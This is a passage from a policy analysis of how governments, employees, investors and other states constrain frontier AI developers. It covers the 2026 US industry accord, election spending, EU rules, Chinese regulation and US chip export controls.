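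The accord carried only a faint threat of legislation. Its text acknowledges that its measures could later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. But Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), and on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Companies therefore had little reason to fear a law from the White House, though they could still fear one from Congress, the states or the European Union.

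Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. More than two months after the signing, none of these deadlines had arrived.

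The dates came a month after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as one would expect from Héritier and Eckert's argument. The timing could also be a coincidence, because officials usually need a few months to work out an agreement's details. The first real test, and an easy one, will be whether all six companies name an auditor by the end of December. It will be harder to tell whether any company delays a profitable model because its auditor objects.

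### Employees, investors and customers

Employees have the most direct influence, because they know about problems early and developers compete hard to hire them. NPR attributes the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to security concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, and lets them report breaches of its policy anonymously. Until July, it had to show its complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Now it must show them to at least 200 people, and the others receive a lightly edited version. Anthropic cited secrecy and its rapid growth, which are reasonable grounds, but fewer employees can now notice if a published report leaves out something important.

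Investors have shown less concern. On the morning of Anthropic's stock market listing in November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, said that the company had activated part of its scaling policy. If the summary is accurate, a warning under Anthropic's own safety rules did not stop a record share sale. The risk of shareholder suits that comes with being listed may slowly change this. Insurers could press developers by charging more for risky practices or refusing to cover them, but there is little public evidence that they have changed a frontier developer's decision.

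The clearest pressure from a large customer was for fewer restrictions. On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published its new policy, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic had begun rewriting the policy before this ultimatum, since it dated a goal in the new roadmap 19 February. It then kept its two limits on military use and lost the Pentagon's business as a result, in the same month that it gave up its promise to pause. Anthropic could keep those limits whatever its competitors did, while a pause would have let them get ahead.

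## What power do developers hold over the governments that regulate them?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had plenty of other customers. Developers can also pressure governments. They can control what a country's regulators learn, pay for election campaigns, ask their home government for help or threaten to leave the country. If officials drop or soften a rule as a result, the developer has leverage over the government.

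Developers know things that regulators don't, bills are easy to block in Congress, and the American government is ready to defend developers in Europe. These advantages help them more than threats to leave, which have achieved little so far, or election spending, which achieved less in 2026 than its donors hoped.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023, just after EU lawmakers extended the draft AI Act to models such as GPT-4, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, TIME).

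The threat lasted two days. Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The Decoder (2023) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, told reporters that individual parts of the draft could change but its general direction would not. Altman then wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", which DW called a U-turn.

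The final Act put duties on general-purpose models despite the exit remark, and OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice. The company's private lobbying may have influenced the Act more than the remark did. A month after the remark, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) cited documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the law while publicly calling for stronger rules. Officials can accept a company's wording for one clause without appearing to give in, which is much harder after a public threat.

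A company's threat to leave a market is credible if complying with the rules there would cost it more than the market is worth. That was hardly true of OpenAI in 2023, since Europe was one of the richest markets available to it.

Even a credible threat to leave fails if the government can manage without the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials value a rule at €2 billion a year. If one developer left and customers could switch to a competitor's similar model, the economy might lose €200 million, and officials should keep the rule. If every leading developer left at once, the loss might be €10 billion, and officials would probably give way. A government should therefore worry more when all the leading developers find a rule intolerable than when one company complains.

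Small countries are more exposed. Singh and Reuel suggest that a threat to relocate is more effective against a country that depends on its technology industry, such as Singapore, where the industry produced 17.7% of GDP in 2024. Frontier developers are only a small part of that industry, though, and do most of their research elsewhere. They have the most bargaining power before they build a data centre, because they cannot move a finished one. Delaying a product, as Apple and Meta did in Europe, is a more believable threat than leaving, because it costs less and the company can reverse it.

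### What only the developer knows

A regulator usually needs a developer's help to examine a model before release, interpret the test results and investigate accidents. Where access is voluntary, as it is for the American testing body CAISI, the developer can decline to renew it. This gives the agency a reason to soften its criticism, even if no one threatens it.

Companies also help to set the standards for testing AI models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that the British and American safety institutes developed many of their testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. Scale AI announced in February 2025 that it would evaluate models for the American institute, and four months later Meta bought 49% of the company. Tests developed with industry can still be useful, but an agency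 that cannot design its own may never look for a weakness that the developer would rather ignore.

Staff also move between developers and governments. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Regulators have good reason to hire former employees, who know where to look for problems and are harder to mislead. But these hires may also share the industry's assumptions or hope to return to its much higher salaries.

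Governments can learn about a developer without relying entirely on its cooperation. Amazon's researchers prompted the June export order against Anthropic, and outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. The AI Office can now fine a company that refuses to answer its questions. But neither outside research nor the threat of fines helps much when the only evidence is in records that nobody outside the company knows to ask for.

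### Money in the 2026 elections

People tied to frontier developers funded both sides of the American election fight over AI regulation through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, took money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules, received $1 million from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections.

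The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published two days after the vote. Two of the races involving Leading the Future were still undecided at that point.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
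| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without it. The Bores race is more informative. Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him.

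His defeat could still have scared other politicians away from regulating AI. Sledge traces this tactic to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a large fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties.

The tactic partly backfired with AI. OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A Public Citizen researcher told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for.

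Many voters cared about AI. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with help from Public First.

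Some of the largest sums were spent on losing candidates. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the last weeks on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections, including over $200 million in Texas, where his Senate candidate lost. His political aims go far beyond AI, so his losses are weak evidence about AI money in particular.

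The Democratic majorities in both chambers do not prove that voters turned against the AI industry's candidates because of AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The results do suggest that money could not protect candidates from an unpopular issue in an unfavourable year.

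Donors also need much less help from Congress to block a law than to pass one. Senate Democrats will still be short of the 60 votes they normally need, so opponents of a frontier AI law could lose three Republicans and still block it. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election.

Politicians may still oppose the interests of donors who support them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Private access to the president may be more effective than campaign spending. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

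### How governments defend their own developers

Governments, including European ones, often treat their leading AI companies as national assets and try to protect them from foreign rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for foundation model developers. France hoped at the time that Mistral AI would become a serious competitor to OpenAI. The final AI Act kept binding duties.

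The United States has much more to defend and more ways to defend it. The Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act on 23 July 2026, ten days before it gained its powers over general-purpose models. It found that Google had favoured its own search services and stopped app developers from steering customers to offers outside its Play Store. American lawmakers had already asked President Trump for a trade investigation into that law and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

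The day after the fine, Trump promised an investigation into EU trade practices. He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed", and said he expected a substantial tariff on European goods. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reported that a Google spokesman thanked the administration for its engagement. Companies sometimes ask for this help directly. MyJoyOnline's *Trump vows to investigate EU over fining of US tech companies* reported Trump's claim that Apple's chief executive phoned him shortly before the 2024 election to complain about European fines.

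The investigation would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president put tariffs on countries whose trade practices the government finds unfair. The United States and the European Union had agreed in 2025 to cap American tariffs on most European goods at 15%, but left digital regulation unsettled. Bade's *Trump droht der EU mit weiteren Zöllen* reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the action against Google endangered the agreement and that he was willing to negotiate if the Union lifted the fines.

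A tariff can cost Europe far more than a fine costs a company. The Union sold the United States goods worth roughly €500 billion in 2024. An extra tariff of five percentage points on that much trade would come to

0.05 × €500 billion = €25 billion a year

or about 28 times the Google fine. American importers would pay part of this, and trade would shrink, so €25 billion is not an estimate of Europe's loss. But it shows why a dispute about one technology company can worry European carmakers, who will then press their own governments to settle it.

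Trump has carried out some such threats and retreated from others, and a new investigation would take months, according to Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*. By early December there was no public sign that the promised digital investigation had formally opened. In November the US trade representative's office proposed tariffs based on a different complaint, that European governments support too much manufacturing (USTR, 2026). The Union would face tariffs of up to 15%, or 20% if consultations fail, and comments are open until 5 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

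Washington has also used visas. In December 2025 the State Department barred Breton, who had left office, and four other Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. That dispute concerned online content, not AI models, but an official preparing a case against an American developer would have noticed that the ban targeted individuals.

Despite this pressure, the AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers a month after Trump's outburst. Asking questions is easy, though, and the pressure will matter more when the Commission has to decide whether to fine an American developer under the AI Act. Soares reports that the groups that urged early enforcement told the Commission that "the credibility of the entire regime" depended on using penalties where appropriate.

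### The AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act, gave companies more time to comply with some rules but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028.

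Lobbying by frontier developers is therefore a poor explanation for the delay to the high-risk rules, because the rules written for those developers stayed in place. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules, but the duties on general-purpose models took effect the following month. Lobbying by the far more numerous companies that make or use high-risk systems is a more likely explanation. Frontier developers still gained a little, since hospitals and employers may buy more AI while the high-risk rules are on hold.

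American pressure was probably not decisive, since the Commission fined Google under one of the laws that Washington complained about most. The pressure may still have made lawmakers keener to show flexibility. Before the Omnibus, the AI Now Institute thought that Europeans would be embarrassed to be seen giving in to the United States, and expected pressure to soften the laws through lenient implementation without changing their text.

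The best explanation for why lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in particular is that the technical standards were late. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following detailed European standards, which were not ready. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, already had the Code of Practice. The Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, tied the start of the high-risk rules to when the standards became available, with the two later dates as final deadlines. Industry may have contributed to the delay in the standards, though, because experts employed by companies do much of the writing.

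The standards alone did not force a delay of more than a year, since the Commission could have issued temporary guidance. Worry about Europe's competitiveness probably made a long delay more attractive. According to the AI Now Institute, right-wing election gains, security fears and Trump's return had turned digital regulation from a source of pride into a liability for the Union. In February 2025, the Commission had already withdrawn a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. On this evidence, the Omnibus shows that businesses in general can get European rules postponed, but not that frontier developers can do the same with the rules aimed at them.

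### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit, such as by keeping out competitors. A few companies with a lot at stake are more likely to follow each draft of a rule than the millions of people who each have a little at stake.

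The AI Now Institute argues that something like this happened with AI safety. Most government work under that name was voluntary and led by industry, so in the institute's view, concern about catastrophic risk brought officials closer to the companies without restraining those companies. It adds that within 15 months, Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. The institute also objected to the legal shield that an early version of California's SB 813 offered certified developers.

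In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. The text of the state laws does not support him, since their most extensive duties apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors, not to start-ups.

Other evidence counts against full capture. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which an agency serving the industry would be unlikely to do. Illinois passed a requirement for yearly outside audits, and the Commission kept its power to fine developers. Capture is also harder when the companies want different things, as the rival super PACs did.

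The laws that large developers supported are harder to interpret. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, which lawmakers weakened before they passed it. Its support could mean that it had influenced the bill, that it already met most of the remaining duties, or that it preferred this law to a stricter one later. Lawmakers may also have weakened the bill so that the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, would sign it.

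Support alone is therefore not evidence that a developer influenced what a law contains. Better evidence would be a developer's written request followed by a matching change in the text, especially if no other group had asked for that change. Representative Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act may provide a case to study. Lau and colleagues report that it would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If those duties disappear before a vote and the developers then endorse the bill, it will be reasonable to suspect that lawmakers removed them in return for that support.

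## Who can constrain developers in China?

The Chinese government can constrain its developers more easily than the US government can constrain Anthropic or OpenAI. It can delay a chatbot's release, undo the sale of a company and stop founders from leaving the country, and no Chinese developer is known to have challenged such an order in court. So far it has used this power mostly to control what chatbots say and to keep technology in China, and much less to prevent a catastrophe. Foreign governments have little direct power over these companies. The United States can limit how much they build by denying them chips, but this doesn't make them develop AI more carefully.

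Chinese AI developers can influence a rule while officials are drafting it, but they have few ways to resist an order. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes officials working out rules with academics, companies and start-ups, while local governments also pursue economic growth. CERRE's description of China's private AI companies as effectively subordinate to the state is therefore slightly too simple.

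### Approval before release

China has no general AI law. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, writes rules for particular kinds of service. Its main rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC before offering the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, registration works like a licence, because officials can test the model and reject it.

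China's content rules require a chatbot to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid it to produce material that endangers national unity or incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard for the security assessment lists 31 risks, most of them about politics, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. Under the standard, a company tests its model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The standard also advises companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these risks.

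The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore use a new model internally for months without registering it, much as it could in Europe.

The regulator's newest binding rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover human-like services such as AI companions. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent for users under 14. Officials softened other parts of the draft, which had required a person to take over when a user seemed suicidal. The final rules require only "necessary intervention measures" and cover only services that offer continuous emotional interaction. These consumer protection rules have little bearing on a model that can break into computer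 networks.

A less noticed measure comes closer to covering AI that developers use internally. In April 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other institutions told companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects also need a review by outside experts. As written, the rules apply earlier in development than most European or American ones, but a company's own committee does the first review, and officials have yet to work out much of the detail.

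### Catastrophic risk

Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk mainly in non-binding documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards body updates about once a year, covers loss of human control over AI. Its second version, from September 2025, also warned that open models would help criminals train malicious ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to saying someone should assess such security flaws more thoroughly.

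A third version followed in September 2026, and the regulator flagged loss of control and biological risks the same month, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. This growing attention has not yet produced matching legal duties. A clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law added no new legal requirements, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the regulator as preferring to update frameworks rather than write binding rules. *AI Safety in China* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term.

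Voluntary promises have not been enough to constrain Chinese developers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of a similar Chinese pledge. Some developers have become more careful since then. Concordia AI's briefs from autumn 2026 mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model and new limits on the use of Moonshot AI's Kimi for cyberattacks.

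The Chinese state does not need a catastrophic-risk law to constrain these companies. If Chinese leaders wanted a developer to stop a training run, they could probably achieve this by meeting with the company. But they would first have to know that the run was dangerous. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American agency is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models, and that China has a similar problem, with at least eight bodies involved.

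### Founders, investors and technology

China has used this power even against a company that had moved abroad. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. According to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, Chinese officials summoned Manus's two founders to Beijing in March 2026 and then barred them from leaving the country. Weeks later, China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal.

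Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that the company nevertheless cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June. In August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and that some users might lose their data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

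China's government showed its leverage when Meta gave up its finished acquisition of Manus, a Singapore company, on China's orders. Manus is not a frontier developer, because it builds agents on top of Western models. But a founder at Moonshot or DeepSeek has even more to lose, with staff, offices and family in China. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that the government also controls these companies' funding, and that American investors now need official approval to put money into Moonshot, StepFun or ByteDance. The United States also restricts these investments, under a law that Congress strengthened in December 2025 (Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026)).

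On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence to send a model's weights or source code abroad if the model meets any one of several criteria, including having 2 trillion parameters, using 10²⁶ operations in training or ranking in the top ten of a leaderboard. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists technologies that the draft would ban from export altogether, such as AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself.

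A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the export controls would help keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). They would be an incomplete safety measure, because they would stop a company from selling foreigners a model that escapes its sandbox, but not from building the model or using it in China.

The catalogue was still a draft in mid-November, but one part is already binding and requires companies to register covered exports in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no earlier revision came with a registration scheme, and suggests that officials want better data before they decide what to license.

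### Chips as a chokepoint

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a government can gain power over companies it does not regulate. They argue that global networks tend to run through a few central points. A state with legal authority over such a point, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds after 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

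The supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints. An American company designs the chip. A factory in Taiwan makes it, using Dutch lithography machines to print the circuits, and then joins it to stacks of fast memory that come mostly from South Korea.

| Stage | Main country | Leading companies | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | ASML | SMEE, far behind |
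| Fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | CXMT |

Three of these four stages are outside the United States, but US export law extends to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers products made entirely abroad if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. In December 2024 the Commerce Department claimed authority over any foreign chipmaking machine that contains even one American chip. It presumes that every machine contains one, so the rule affects virtually every such machine in the world, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory.

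America's allies still matter because their companies make the chipmaking machines and their governments have to help enforce the rules. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so American policy costs the Netherlands real money.

### American chip policy in 2026

The controls began in October 2022, and the Trump administration has since both loosened and tightened them. In January 2026 it formally allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers. The conditions included a third-party review and limits tied to US sales, and President Trump linked approval to a 25% fee (Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026)).

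Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. The reason is not clear from these figures, but American conditions, China's preference for its own chips and the companies' caution could all have contributed.

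Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips that they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November is meant to end this practice. It requires a licence to supply or use advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

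The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, and full theoretical speed, that many H100s would need

10²⁵ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 13 million seconds

or about five months, to reach the AI Act's threshold, and more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The limit also applies to linked data centres taken together. If officials can enforce it, Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad to answer customers' questions, but not to train a frontier model.

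The legal basis is doubtful, given the department's earlier advice on remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The department now claims that its rules have barred these rentals to Chinese companies since 2023, which would mean that data centres broke the law even though they followed the rules as officials enforced them.

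Congress may soon settle part of this. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill. Neither chamber had voted on the final bill by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, a literal version of Farrell and Newman's panopticon. Under the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines and then impose controls on the allies' companies anyway.

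### Do the controls work?

Chinese developers seem short of computing power. China has only about a tenth of the world's total, and its companies would have had little reason to rent so many chips in Malaysia if they had enough at home. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* argues that limited access to chips makes it hard for developers to serve users while training the next model. Publishing a model's weights lets others supply the computing power to run it.

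A shortage of chips has not kept Chinese developers from building strong models. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Within a day it passed Anthropic's Fable 5 to become the first Chinese model to top a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). One coding leaderboard is a narrow measure, however, and K3 is poor evidence about China's own chips unless Moonshot reveals which chips it used for training.

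Opponents of the controls argue that the controls create the competitors they were meant to hold back. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares chips with satellites. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts. He says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, but gives no source.

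If the Huawei figure is right, the 880,000 approved American chips equal about nine months of Huawei's shipments. Huawei is growing fast, but the licences would still have added greatly to Chinese developers' supply, especially since an H200 outperforms most Chinese chips. The satellite comparison also understates how hard it is to replace ASML's machines, though the controls give China a strong reason to keep trying.

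Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which are more advanced than the H200, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping Chinese firms get restricted chips. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

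US chip export controls probably limit how many models Chinese developers can train and how many customers they can serve more than they limit the quality of the best model. They have not given Washington a say in safety, and none of the reported conditions on H200 sales concerned how the buyer tests its models. The United States could offer chips in return for safety tests, but while it only withholds them, Chinese developers cannot get more chips by being careful.

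### Italy and DeepSeek

A foreign regulator can also try to close its own market to a Chinese developer. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

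The order made the app harder to get, but DeepSeek had little business in Italy and no visible reason to change its product elsewhere. Italy's competition authority had more success with a narrower demand. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. It closed the case about six months later, after the company made binding promises to improve the warnings.

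Neither authority could do much about the model itself. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an Italian company can download them and run the model on its own computers. No data then go to China, which removes the privacy problem that prompted the January order. But local copies increase the risk that the model helps someone make a weapon, because the developer can no longer watch for misuse and users can remove the safeguards.

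Model size somewhat limits this freedom. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which requires about 20 H200 GPUs just to hold them. Most people would therefore use K3 through a cloud company, and a regulator can order cloud companies in its territory to stop offering it. But the regulator cannot give that order to a host abroad, and people can run smaller models on ordinary computers. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) urge policymakers to find out how people actually use Chinese open models before acting against them.

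The best time to control an open model is before it is published. At that stage, only the developer and the Chinese government can control a Chinese model. In July, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference to encourage open source. Officials may nevertheless introduce stricter rules for some open models than for others, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

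October's draft could give officials the means to constrain developers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through an online interface, because the weights stay with the provider. Developers could need a licence to publish the weights of a model above the thresholds, though the ministries plan to grant licences for open-source technology automatically. Colville asks whether this will amount to more than paperwork. Officials have not proposed making safety tests a condition of the licence, but doing so would give them a check on open models that no foreign regulator has.

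## How much does one country's rule change if others do not follow?

A safety test in China would bind only Chinese developers, just as the Commerce Department's order in June bound only an American one. Critics of regulation argue that a rule in a single country therefore does little. A developer that finds the rule expensive can move the work abroad. If it stays and obeys, its customers can switch to a less restricted foreign competitor. Either way, the risky activity continues and the country that made the rule loses business.

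Displacement occurs when a regulated activity moves to a place or competitor that the rule does not reach. The June order left plenty of opportunity for this, because a Chinese model that could find the same software vulnerabilities stayed available while Anthropic's models were switched off.

Nobody seems to have measured how much frontier AI development moves abroad when one country regulates it. Climate policy offers a rough comparison, since factories may move to countries without a carbon price. Branger and Quirion reviewed 25 studies in 2014 and found that most estimates of the increase in emissions abroad were 5% to 25% of the cut at home. These estimates come from economic models, and AI companies may respond differently from factories. Still, they are far below 100%, the level at which the increase abroad would cancel out the cut at home.

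The displacement argument is strong against a law in a small country with few developers, but much weaker against one in the United States, where most frontier developers and their computers are.

### A game between governments and companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe displacement in *AI regulation* as the result of a three-step game. A government first decides whether to regulate what companies do in its territory. Most governments start with local rules because they have police, agencies and information at home, and enforcing a law abroad is expensive.

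In the second step, companies comply, evade or leave. Lancieri and colleagues use "evade" only for a company that moves an activity to a country with looser rules but still hopes to serve customers in the first country. Google did this with Google Books, scanning the books in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected it and European copyright law did not apply to the scanning. Europeans could still use the service.

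The AI Act requires AI developers to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer worried about copyright therefore has a reason to train its models there.

A country's rule is harder to evade when the product is bulky, because a government can stop cars at a port, while an online casino can reach customers without passing through one. A frontier AI chatbot crosses borders as easily as a casino's website, but the data centre that trained it is about as hard to move as a car factory.

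In the third step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law abroad. After an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which lets American investigators with a warrant demand data from US companies wherever the companies keep it. The AI Act covered foreign developers from the start, so the Union combined the first and third steps.

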